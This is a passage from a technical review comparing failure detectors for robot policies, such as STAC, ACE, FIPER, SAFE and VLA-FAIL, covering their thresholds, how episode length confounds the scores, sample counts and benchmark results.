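| Average | 0.68 (0.52 / 0.83) | 0.74 (0.92 / 0.56) | 0.78 (0.92 / 0.65) |

ACE's lead over STAC comes mostly from Sorting and Pretzel. On Pretzel, ACE detects about three more failures out of ten than STAC does. The two scores tie on Push-T, where ACE detects nearly every failure but also flags more than half of the successes, while STAC detects half the failures with few false alarms. STAC is better on Push Chair.

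ACE raises its alarms earlier, after 25% of the time limit on average, compared with 42% for STAC and 30% for FIPER. To reward early detection, Römer and colleagues propose timestep-wise accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy except that a failure detected after a fraction t of the time limit counts as 1 − t instead of 1. FIPER averages 0.65 on this measure, ACE 0.63 and STAC 0.57. The differences look small partly because a monitor scores 0.50 if it never raises an alarm or always raises one immediately. On Push-T, STAC is slightly ahead of ACE even on this measure, by 0.58 to 0.56.

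Adding the novelty score to ACE raises average balanced accuracy by 0.04. Push Chair accounts for most of this gain, and Pretzel for most of the rest. On the simulated tasks the difference is at most 0.01, so the case for combining the two scores depends largely on 40 real episodes.

The novelty score alone averaged 0.67, making it a less accurate alarm than ACE, even though Römer and colleagues found a wider gap for scores based on observations than for scores based on actions when they compared the raw scores of successes in unfamiliar situations with those of failures in familiar ones. They conclude from this gap that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. But a gap between averages evidently doesn't guarantee a good threshold, because alarms depend on the highest scores in each episode.

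The figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic for every method, because the FIPER paper used the test results to choose the settings. For each method, it picked the window length (up to 50 predictions) and the type of threshold that gave the highest timestep-wise accuracy over all five tasks. Computing that accuracy requires failed episodes, so an engineer with only successful recordings could not repeat this selection, even though FIPER needs no failed episodes for training or calibration.

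### AND, OR and three kinds of threshold

Römer and colleagues tried three types of threshold. The constant threshold is the conformal quantile of the highest scores in the calibration rollouts. The band follows the average score of successful episodes over time and adds a margin wide enough that most whole episodes stay below it. Both come with a bound on false alarms. The third type, which they call time-varying, treats every time step separately:

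γ(t) = μ(t) + z · σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the successful episodes' scores at time t, and z is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.64.

The main results for ACE and FIPER use the time-varying threshold, which the false-alarm guarantee does not cover. Even if the scores are normally distributed, δ limits the chance of a false alarm only at a single time step. The chance of at least one false alarm during an episode is higher. With 20 independent steps and δ = 0.05, it would be 64%. Real scores depend strongly on the preceding ones, so the increase is smaller, but it does not disappear.

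The ablation compares all three thresholds under both ways of combining the scores.

| Combination | Threshold | Balanced accuracy | TPR | TNR | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | band | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| AND | constant | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| AND | time-varying | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| OR | band | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| OR | constant | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
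| OR | time-varying | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With AND, the band is as accurate as the time-varying threshold and has a guarantee. But it catches fewer failures and catches them later, at 47% of the time limit instead of 30%. Römer and colleagues prefer the earlier alarms because they want to predict failures, but they acknowledge that the better choice depends on the job. An early warning may justify many false alarms during surgery, whereas in a warehouse someone has to check each alarm and a misplaced parcel does little harm.

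A TNR of 0.65 means about a third of successful episodes trigger an alarm. If a robot succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes and FIPER's average rates held, FIPER would catch nine of the ten failures and raise more than 30 false alarms, so over three quarters of its alarms would be wrong. Most of the test episodes involved unfamiliar situations, so FIPER might do better in familiar ones. Römer and colleagues say an accuracy of 78% may be too low for an assembly line.

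Even the guaranteed thresholds had false-alarm rates of 13% and 16%, above the 1% to 10% they were set for. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar successes, and the researchers also trained the novelty score on the same episodes they used for calibration. The band has another problem on the real tasks because it splits the calibration rollouts into two groups and uses only one to set the margin. If ten rollouts are split evenly, that group has five, which is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/6.

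Römer and colleagues take the high TPR under AND as evidence that most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and high entropy. The OR results weaken this argument. With time-varying thresholds, 95% of successful episodes triggered a warning from at least one score. ACE alone flagged only 44% of successes in its best setting, so the novelty score must have flagged most of the others. If the novelty score warns in nearly every episode, its warnings during failures are weak evidence that novelty caused the failures.

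### How much of a running total is elapsed time?

Römer and colleagues object mainly to STAC's running total. A score that added one point at every prediction, whatever the policy did, could still appear to detect failures. If successful episodes ended within 20 predictions and failed ones ran to a time limit of 30, a threshold of 20 would separate them perfectly. The monitor would raise its alarm at the 21st prediction, based only on how long the episode had run.

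Episode lengths can differ this much in practice. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that also take a language instruction. On the simulated LIBERO-Spatial tasks, successful episodes had a median of 13 predictions and failed ones had 28. The number of predictions alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so practically every failure lasted longer than every success.

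Römer and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing a running total with a sliding window for several scores, using a constant threshold for both. The running total sometimes improved accuracy but raised alarms much later. It also worked much better on tasks where failed episodes were much longer than successful ones. They conclude that it detects failures mainly by their length.

The Push-T results fit this explanation. Agia and colleagues detected 95% of failures with the running total, while Römer and colleagues, using STAC with a window of 15 predictions on recordings from the same source, detected 49%. But slight, persistent inconsistency, which the running total was partly meant to catch, also has less time to build up in a short window. The two experiments also used different thresholds, so the drop does not measure the effect of window length alone.

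Two results partly answer the objection. All of Sentinel's baselines except the vision-language models used the same running total, as Agia restates in his dissertation. If episode length were enough to detect failures, these baselines should all have detected nearly every one, but on Close Box summed variance detected only 26%, compared with 99% for STAC. Agia and colleagues also show that STAC's total grows faster in failed episodes, whereas a total that measured only elapsed time would grow at the same rate in all episodes.

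On boxes of familiar sizes, the two scores based on pretrained image networks caught every failure, after 15.7 and 17.9 seconds on average. The images contained little that was unusual, so these late alarms may well be due to length. STAC caught the same failures after 7.2 seconds. On unfamiliar boxes, however, STAC was about as slow as the denoising loss and one of the image-network scores, so length is harder to rule out there.

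The reply is only partial because summing helps some scores more than others. If a score adds a similar amount at every step and varies little between successful episodes, its sum closely tracks elapsed time and can flag failures simply because they run long. A score that varies widely between successes needs a high threshold, which a long failure may never reach. STAC could therefore outperform variance partly because it is steadier. A baseline that only measured elapsed time would have helped to settle this, but neither group reports one.

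A sliding window reduces the effect of episode length but does not eliminate it, because longer episodes contain more windows and so have more chances to cross a constant threshold. For this reason, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* rejects the highest windowed score as an episode score, along with every other statistic of a whole episode. Still, the effect can be much smaller than with a running total, which could turn a difference between 13 and 28 predictions into perfect detection. If each prediction has the same independent chance of an alarm, and 13 predictions together have a 5% chance, then 28 predictions have a 10% chance.

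On Push-T and Push Chair, ACE's windowed sum is a running total, like STAC's. ACE's best window length was 45 predictions, while Push-T episodes last at most 38 and Push Chair episodes at most 22, so the window always covers the whole episode. ACE differs from STAC in its threshold, which compares the total to those of successful episodes at the same point in time.

That comparison controls for length only while enough successful episodes are still running. Afterwards, the program has to fill in the missing values, and if it repeats each episode's final total, a long failure can still exceed the threshold through length alone. This probably matters little on Push-T, where ACE's alarms came after about 12 predictions. Successes there last about 18, according to an estimate from the reported averages that assumes all failed episodes run to the limit. Römer and colleagues point out that the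 time-varying threshold also assumes that successes follow a similar schedule, so a robot that grasps an object on its second attempt may look abnormal merely because it is late.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses a cleaner test that compares a failing episode at time t only with episodes still running at time t, so episode length can't distinguish them. Using only the first few predictions of every episode would also work, but would test only early detection. In the paper's test on standard LIBERO-Spatial, no detector, including one based on temporal consistency, was distinguishable from chance. There were only 14 failures in 500 episodes, so this result reflects a lack of data and is not evidence that the scores are useless.

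### When the policy chooses between good options

Römer and colleagues' second criticism of STAC is that it peaks when a policy commits to one of several good options. ACE falls instead, and in the steering example it drops from 1 bit before the robot chooses a side to 0 afterwards.

Since calibration raises STAC's threshold to allow for such peaks, STAC should miss failures instead of raising false alarms. It did miss many failures on Sorting, Stacking and Push-T, which all offer several options. STAC detected between 9% and 49% of failures on these tasks, while ACE detected between 76% and 99%.

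These detection rates exaggerate the difference between STAC and ACE, because STAC used the constant threshold and ACE used the more sensitive time-varying one. Switching from the constant to the time-varying threshold raised FIPER's own TPR from 0.59 to 0.91. On Push-T, the two scores tied in balanced accuracy despite their different TPRs, which shows how large a gap in TPR can come from a different balance between missed failures and false alarms.

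Sorting is better evidence for the criticism, because STAC flagged 14% of successes there and only 9% of failures, which can't be explained by how one balances false alarms against missed failures. But the settings were unfavourable to STAC in other ways. Römer and colleagues sampled 32 chunks on Sorting and Stacking, whereas Agia and colleagues had used 256 on the tasks with several options. Consecutive predictions also overlapped by only four steps. ACE worked with the same 32 samples, so it may just need fewer than STAC. That would be a practical advantage, but it wouldn't show that ACE handles multimodality better.

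If people demonstrate a task in highly varied ways, a well-trained policy reproduces that variety, so ACE is high even when the policy succeeds. Calibration then raises the threshold, and Römer and colleagues expect ACE to miss more failures on such tasks. They tested only policies trained for a single task. Other groups later applied ACE to VLAs, which learn from much more varied demonstrations.

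## Tests of the sampling scores by other groups

Agia et al. and Römer et al. each reported that their own method did best overall. Three other groups have since rerun the sampling scores as baselines, but each was introducing a rival detector, so their comparisons aren't neutral either.

### Competitors that also learn only from successes

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared STAC with eight other scores on four simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark: putting a square nut on a rod, moving a can into a bin, assembling a frame, and using two arms to transfer a hammer. In half of the test conditions, they raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the episode, as if someone had bumped it. Their main results are for flow-matching policies, which succeeded in 53% to 98% of episodes, depending on the condition.

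None of the nine scores needs failed episodes for training. The strongest, called logpZO, measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A flow-matching network f learns to turn observations from the demonstrations into Gaussian noise. For a new observation O, the monitor takes a single step,

Z = O + f(O, 0)

and uses the squared length ‖Z‖² as the score. A familiar observation should give a Z that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to give a longer Z. The runner-up, RND, is the kind of novelty score that FIPER uses, except that here it takes the predicted actions as input along with the observation.

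Xu and colleagues ran STAC with 256 samples, MMD and the settings from Push-T. They kept STAC's running total and constant threshold, but gave the other scores a threshold that changes over the episode. They left out the vision-language model that Sentinel pairs with STAC, to keep the monitor fast.

The four tasks, with and without the camera bump, make eight conditions. For each condition the researchers ranked the scores by balanced accuracy and by an accuracy weighted by the share of successes, which gives 16 rankings.

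| Score | Rankings in the top three | Rankings in first place |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 (the paper gives both) |
| RND | 10 | 2 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 |
| PCA-kmeans, a distance from the training observations | 3 | 0 |

Although the paper favours learned scores overall, STAC ranked in the top three almost as often as RND and ranked first more often. The rankings don't show how large the differences were, however. On the nut task with a steady camera, STAC's total scores for failures and successes overlapped so much that it missed most failures.

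STAC's clearest weakness was that in nearly all conditions it was the slowest score, and its alarms came after an average successful episode would have ended. This fits Römer and colleagues' finding that running totals raise alarms much later than sliding windows.

The learned scores also have a weakness. When Xu and colleagues tested two real tasks with towels, using thresholds set in familiar conditions, most methods raised too many false alarms in unfamiliar conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. STAC was too slow to run on the real robots, so we don't know whether it would have done better.

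### Ten samples from a general-purpose policy

The next comparison used VLAs rather than policies trained for one task. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) wanted a single detector that works across many tasks, including tasks for which nobody has collected failures. Their detector, also called SAFE, is a small neural network that estimates the risk of failure from the VLA's internal features. Unlike the scores in the Robomimic comparison, it is trained on episodes labelled as successes or failures. It has two versions, SAFE-MLP, which treats each prediction separately and adds up the results, and SAFE-LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier predictions.

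Gu and colleagues tested it on three VLAs. π0 generates action chunks by flow matching, while π0-FAST and OpenVLA generate actions as a series of discrete tokens, as a language model generates text. The researchers ran all three models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and held out three of the tasks as unseen. They also tested a reproduction of π0 on eight tasks from another simulator, SimplerEnv.

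For the disagreement scores they drew K = 10 samples per prediction. The simplest of these scores is action total variation:

trace(cov(A¹ … Aᴷ))

The trace of the samples' covariance matrix is the sum of the variances of each number in the action. This is the same as the sample variance from the previous section, so it has the same problem when good options lie far apart. Gu and colleagues also calculated it separately for the position, rotation and gripper parts of the action. Cluster entropy, which is closer to ACE, groups nearby samples and computes the entropy of the group sizes.

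They ran STAC with ten samples, MMD and a bandwidth of 1, and added a cheaper variant called STAC-Single. It uses only one action chunk per prediction and measures how much that chunk disagrees with the previous one on the overlap. For batches of one, STAC's squared MMD reduces to

D = 2 − 2 · κ(a, b)

where a is the old segment and b the new one. The score then depends only on how far apart the two segments are, and the monitor needs no extra samples.

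The table shows the AUROC on unseen tasks, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published figures, excluding OpenVLA. Gu and colleagues could not apply STAC to OpenVLA because it predicts one action at a time. Their averages for the other scores include OpenVLA, which puts those scores at a disadvantage compared with STAC because OpenVLA's failures were the hardest to detect.

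| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0 reproduction | Average, unseen tasks | Average, seen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action total variation | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Position only | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rotation only | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Gripper only | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
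| STAC | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| STAC-Single | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Gu and colleagues cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one, so episode length can't account for the LIBERO figures or give running totals an unfair advantage. The cut also discards any evidence of failure that appears later.

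STAC's results depend heavily on the policy. On π0-FAST it had the highest AUROC of any method on unseen tasks, while on π0 it was no better than chance. A difference in how the two policies fail may explain this. Gu and colleagues describe π0-FAST's main failure on LIBERO as unstable actions that take the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view, which STAC should detect. In one of their examples from the reproduction of π0, the robot misses its grasp but carries on with the placing motion, as a confident policy would. They did not sort failures by type, so this explanation is a conjecture.

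The AUROC of total variation is almost the same as that of its gripper part alone for every policy, so the gripper commands evidently dominate the sum. On π0, disagreement among samples about opening or closing the gripper is a useful warning of failure, while disagreement about position gives little warning. Agia and colleagues left the gripper commands out of STAC, and ACE also excludes them, so both scores may lack the most informative part of π0's output.

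Gu and colleagues tested only STAC-Single from this family on a real robot arm, because drawing several samples was too slow. They used 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. STAC-Single had an AUROC of 0.45 on seen tasks and 0.38 on unseen ones, compared with 0.87 and 0.64 for SAFE-MLP. An AUROC below 0.5 means that failures tended to have lower scores than successes. This could happen if the robot stopped moving in many of the failures, since a stationary robot can keep predicting the same actions. Gu and colleagues show one such failure. But the result on unseen tasks varied a lot with the choice of tasks (a standard deviation of 0.10 over five splits), so it might also be due to chance.

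### A consistency score without an overlap

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, applied STAC to OpenVLA. At each time step they drew ten actions and computed the MMD between these and the ten drawn at the next step. This changes what the score measures, because the two sets of actions belong to different moments, whereas STAC compares two predictions for the same moment.

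If the robot in the steering example turns right and then straightens up as planned, the old and new predictions agree where they overlap, so STAC gives zero. The adapted version compares a steering value of +1 with 0, and with a bandwidth of 1 it gives 2 − 2 · exp(−1), or 1.26. It therefore gives a high score to any quick change in the robot's actions, even a planned one. It also gives a score near zero to a robot that is stuck and keeps repeating an action.

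Park and colleagues also tested EigenScore, which comes from research on detecting false statements by language models:

log det(Σ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the samples, and ε is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. The determinant multiplies the variances along the matrix's principal directions, whereas total variation adds them. If the variance is 1 in one direction and rises from 0.01 to 0.1 in another, total variation rises only from 1.01 to 1.10, but EigenScore (ignoring ε) rises from −4.6 to −2.3. EigenScore can therefore detect growing disagreement in a part of the action that normally varies very little. With only one dimension, it is the logarithm of the variance, so it is also higher for a clean split between two good options than for an even scatter.

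Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns from labelled failures, as SAFE does, but unlike SAFE it doesn't treat every moment of a failed episode as a failure. One training objective pushes the highest score in a failed episode above the highest score in a successful one. A second pushes the scores after the sharpest rise in a failed episode above those before it.

The tests used two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench. The policy on VLABench was π0.5, a successor to π0. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

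| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster entropy | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| EigenScore | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| STAC (adapted for OpenVLA) | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| ACE | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.48 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
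| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.71 |

None of the four disagreement scores that Park and colleagues tested was consistently the best. OpenVLA lacks the overlap that the original STAC needs, but an adapted STAC did at least as well on it as the original did on the two policies that have the overlap. The missing overlap therefore doesn't explain STAC's weak results with VLAs.

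The gap to Hide-and-Seek is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from using labelled failures. The training set had 210 episodes, of which about 33 would be failures at π0's success rate of 84%. This suggests that a few dozen labelled failures may be enough to beat every disagreement score, which is a strong practical reason to collect some where this is safe.

There is less evidence about competitors that need no labelled failures. Gu and colleagues and Park and colleagues used failures even in the novelty scores, by subtracting an observation's distance to failed episodes from its distance to successful ones, or by training a second network on the failures. Scores based on the probabilities of a VLA's action tokens need no failures, but on OpenVLA they were close to chance in both papers. Park and colleagues also prompted a general vision-language model to judge from the video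 whether the robot was failing. They tested this only on OpenVLA, where its balanced accuracy over seen and unseen tasks together was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for EigenScore, the best disagreement score. However, the vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per step.

### Why the scores did worse than in the original papers

Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of about 96% for STAC with MMD on unfamiliar boxes. Römer and colleagues reported an average of 74% for ACE. With VLAs, the balanced accuracy of both scores is mostly between 50% and 67%. These experiments differ in several ways, and the papers test few of the differences separately.

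The number of samples may well explain the difference in results. Agia and colleagues used 32 or 256, while both VLA comparisons used ten. With fewer samples, STAC's MMD estimate is noisier. In the steering example, for the policy that keeps both sides open, the noise adds about 0.10 to each comparison when ten samples are used and 0.004 when 256 are used. With ten samples, five comparisons add about as much noise to the running total as a real commitment to one side, which scores 0.49. The noise also grows as the samples spread out, so with few samples STAC partly measures sampling spread. For ACE, ten samples limit the entropy to 3.3 bits per time step, compared with 5 bits for 32 samples.

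Neither VLA comparison varied the number of samples, so we can only guess how it affected their results. Two findings suggest that the number of samples doesn't fully explain STAC's results. Xu and colleagues used 256 samples and still found STAC slow and, on the nut task, poor at separating failures from successes. In Gu and colleagues' tests on π0, STAC-Single did much better with one sample than STAC did with ten. One possible reason is that STAC-Single compares the new chunk with the one the robot executed, so the score need not rise when the policy commits to one side. However, using single samples also exposes STAC-Single to chance conflicts between them, which STAC's batches are meant to avoid.

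The later tests also require one detector to cover many tasks. Suppose successful episodes of an easy task have a score of 1 and failures a score of 2, while in a more varied task successes have a score of 3 and failures a score of 4. The score separates failures perfectly within each task. But if we pool equal numbers of episodes from both tasks, the AUROC drops to 0.75, because failures in the easy task score lower than successes in the varied one. For the same reason, no single threshold works for both tasks. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating each task separately. Reporting the AUROC for each task would show how much the problem affects the later results, but the published figures combine the tasks.

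The disagreement scores seem to lose little accuracy just because a task is new. They aren't trained on the seen tasks, so they can't overfit to them. In Gu and colleagues' results, action total variation had an average AUROC of about 0.71 on both seen and unseen tasks (with OpenVLA included), while logpZO fell from 0.80 to 0.71 and SAFE-MLP from 0.81 to 0.78.

The choice of threshold affects some of the comparisons, but not those that use AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. A badly chosen threshold therefore cannot explain why STAC was at chance on π0 in Gu and colleagues' tests. Park and colleagues averaged results over time-varying thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, whereas Agia and colleagues had aimed for 5%. Park and colleagues also define STAC's score as the distance at a single prediction, without the running total, so it can't pick up slight but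 persistent inconsistency. Xu and colleagues tested STAC with a time-varying threshold as a separate variant, but their rankings use the version with a constant threshold.

Tuning effort is harder to assess, and it is where Gu and colleagues' interest in their own method, SAFE, matters most. On π0, they searched 135 combinations of settings for SAFE-MLP. For STAC they tried two, with and without a running total, and kept the bandwidth at 1 for every policy, whereas Agia and colleagues had adapted it to each task. If the bandwidth is much larger than the distances between samples, MMD mostly compares the averages of the two batches and can miss a change from one option to two. If it is much smaller, every sample looks different from every other, and with ten samples the score stays near 0.2 whatever the policy does. STAC has fewer settings to tune than a neural network, so some imbalance is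 natural, but a search over bandwidths would have made the comparison fairer.

Other detectors also did worse when other groups tested them. SAFE-LSTM performed about as well as SAFE-MLP in Gu and colleagues' own tests on unseen tasks, but on π0 Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.61 for SAFE-LSTM and 0.80 for SAFE-MLP. Both papers' results also vary widely depending on which tasks are held out. For STAC on π0, the standard deviation of the AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.21 over three splits, which is larger than most differences between methods.

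The best-replicated finding is STAC's failure on π0. Both groups tested π0 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks and found STAC at chance level, with an AUROC of 0.48 and a balanced accuracy of 0.49. These results show that STAC with ten samples and standard settings is not enough to monitor this policy. Because the two tests share the simulator, the policy and the small number of samples, they don't show that STAC would fail on π0 with 256 samples.

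## Comparing single successive predictions: VLA-FAIL and ActProbe

STAC might do better on large policies with more than ten samples per prediction, but a working robot has little time to generate them. *VLA-FAIL* reports how long two VLAs take to generate one action chunk on an RTX 5090, a fast desktop graphics card. π0.5, with 3.6 billion parameters, takes 77 milliseconds, and X-VLA, with 0.9 billion, takes 136. Only 17 of X-VLA's 136 milliseconds go to processing the images and the instruction, which needs to happen only once per observation. Most of the rest presumably goes to the flow-matching steps, which have to run again for every sample.

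A GPU can process samples in parallel, but STAC and ACE were still too slow for live control with 32 samples, so the researchers computed both scores afterwards from recordings. Waiting for a monitor can also do harm, because the robot then acts on an older image and may drift into unfamiliar states.

Two monitors from 2026, VLA-FAIL and ActProbe, therefore use only the previous action chunk and the new one, which the policy generates anyway, as STAC-Single does. The complete VLA-FAIL monitor, including a second score that needs an extra pass through the network, adds 3 milliseconds on X-VLA and 1 millisecond on π0.5.

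### Dividing the disagreement by the movement

VLA-FAIL's consistency score is called action chunk consistency (ACC), although a high value means that the chunks disagree. It uses only the three coordinates of the robot's hand position. Let a be the old prediction for the overlap and b the new one. For each coordinate d, the monitor first measures how far the hand is about to move:

r_d = max(largest b_d − smallest b_d, r_min)

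It then averages the absolute differences over all overlapping steps i and coordinates d:

e = mean of |a_{i,d} − b_{i,d}| / r_d

Finally, it smooths the result over successive predictions:

s ← 0.9 · s + 0.1 · e

The division makes the score relative to how far the hand is about to move. A 1 cm mismatch counts as 0.05 if the hand is about to travel 20 cm, but as 0.5 if it is about to travel 2 cm, where a centimetre is more likely to spoil a grasp. The floor r_min keeps the score from becoming very large when the robot stands still. The researchers set it to 0.01 on the real robot because the division amplified sensor noise at lower values.

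The division helped most in simulation. On one set of tasks with X-VLA, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR, explained below) from 0.75 to 0.96. The gains on the real robot were small, and AUCPR fell from 0.90 to 0.83 on one task, Drawer with X-VLA.

Smoothing distinguishes a single change of plan from repeated changes. If e jumps to 1 for one prediction and then returns to 0, the score rises to only 0.1. If e stays at 1, the score reaches 0.65 after ten predictions. With k = 10, ten predictions span a hundred time steps, so smoothing also delays the alarm. In the researchers' tests on Drawer, more smoothing made detection more accurate but later, and an intermediate value worked best overall. Their appendix gives the factor as 0.1 instead of 0.9, evidently because it states the weight of the new value, not the old one.

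ACC needs no failed episodes to run, but the researchers chose r_min and the smoothing factor by a small search on one real task and one simulated set that were also in the final tests. ACC also needs successive predictions to overlap. Its accuracy fell as the overlap shrank, though it kept some ability to detect failures even with one shared time step.

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which *VLA-FAIL* cites as concurrent work, also treats the discrepancy between overlapping chunks as a sign of failure.

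### Six tasks on a real robot

VLA-FAIL fine-tuned both policies on 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks. In Blocks, the robot stacks one small block on another. In Drawer, it opens a drawer, puts in all the red cubes and closes it. In Cups, it puts any one of five cups into a larger one, and the demonstrations cover every possible combination. Kitchen is a long sequence with a toy pot and pan. In Stack T, the robot stands one T-shaped object on another. In Mixer, a spoken-style instruction determines which cup it puts into a toy mixer.

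Every episode ran to the time limit, even after the robot had succeeded, so episode length could not reveal which episodes failed. This is a better control than most earlier tests had, but it is incomplete because a successful robot returns to its home position and stays there, while a failing one may keep trying and so has more time to produce a high score.

The monitor combines ACC with last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), which measures how far the network's internal features lie from those it produced on the training data. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

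The evaluation uses two measures that don't depend on a particular threshold, AUCPR and AUCPDT. AUCPR is the average precision over all levels of recall, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is another name for the TPR. A perfect score gets 1, and a random score gets roughly the share of episodes that failed. For AUCPDT, the detection time of a failed episode is the time of its first alarm as a fraction of the time limit, or 1 if the failure is missed. AUCPDT is the area under the curve of average detection time against required precision, from the share of episodes that failed up to 1. Lower values are better, and the worst possible value is the share of episodes that succeeded.

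Each cell gives AUCPR, then AUCPDT.

| Policy and task | Share of failures | STAC | ACC | LLMD | ACC or LLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Blocks | 0.44 | 0.84 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.27 |
| π0.5, Drawer | 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.47 |
| π0.5, Cups | 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.49 |
| π0.5, Kitchen | 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.99 / 0.17 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.74 / 0.28 |
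| π0.5, Stack T | 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.12 | 0.95 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.10 |
| π0.5, Mixer | 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.28 | 0.77 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 |
| X-VLA, Blocks | 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.26 | 0.86 / 0.25 |
| X-VLA, Drawer | 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.33 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.91 / 0.22 |
| X-VLA, Cups | 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.42 | 0.97 / 0.28 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.28 |
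| X-VLA, Kitchen | 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.21 |
| X-VLA, Stack T | 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.98 / 0.09 | 0.97 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.08 |
| X-VLA, Mixer | 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.14 | 0.98 / 0.11 | 0.97 / 0.11 |

The π0.5 rows are the fairer comparison between ACC and STAC. ACC leads on four tasks, ties on Cups, and trails on Drawer. Its average AUCPR over the six tasks is 0.83, compared with 0.78 for STAC. STAC's lead on Drawer could be due to chance, because that task had fewer than 40 failed episodes. The published confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they reflect only repeated sampling on the same episodes.

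STAC does much worse in the X-VLA rows, but these results are suspect. On five of the six tasks, its AUCPR is below the share of failures and its AUCPDT is exactly the worst possible value. An uninformative score should do about as well or slightly better. For these same five tasks, the paper lists an overlap of 10 steps, although H = 30 and k = 10 give an overlap of 20. The paper lists 20 for Cups, where STAC works. Perhaps the program compared the wrong time steps for STAC, but ACC did well with the same listed overlap, and nothing in the paper confirms a fault.

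Another possible cause is the median heuristic, which adapts STAC's bandwidth to the samples. When a robot has finished and stands still, its samples may lie so close together that tiny differences look large. That would raise the score in successful episodes, though it doesn't explain why Cups is an exception. Until the cause is known, the gap between 0.92 and 0.35 on Blocks is poor evidence that ACC is the better score.

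### When ACC needed its partner

Adding LLMD helped most on Drawer, where with X-VLA it raised AUCPR from 0.83 to 0.91 and lowered AUCPDT from 0.33 to 0.22. According to *VLA-FAIL*, LLMD tends to do better when a policy retries the same action endlessly or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene, because successive chunks can agree even though the policy is failing. ACC does better when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, as in Blocks and Kitchen.

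The paper concludes that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The π0.5 results support this less clearly, since ACC alone averages 0.83 and the combination averages 0.77. On Kitchen, LLMD's AUCPR varied between runs depending on the random noise LLMD uses, and including LLMD made the combination score well below ACC.

The combination looks more useful when the monitor has to use a fixed threshold. The researchers set thresholds from 20 successful episodes, with a 5% limit on false alarms. With so few episodes, one unusual success can raise the threshold a lot. On Stack T with π0.5, ACC then caught only 35% of failures despite its AUCPR of 0.95, while the two scores together caught 66%. On Drawer with X-VLA, combining the scores raised the share of failures caught from 40% to 96%. On Mixer with π0.5, it raised the share from 17% to only 33%, while ACE caught 77%. The combination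 can also raise more false alarms, up to 10%, because each score has its own 5% limit.

For the simulation experiments, the researchers ran about 2,400 episodes in each of four task sets from LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks. The table gives averages over the four sets, again with AUCPR first.

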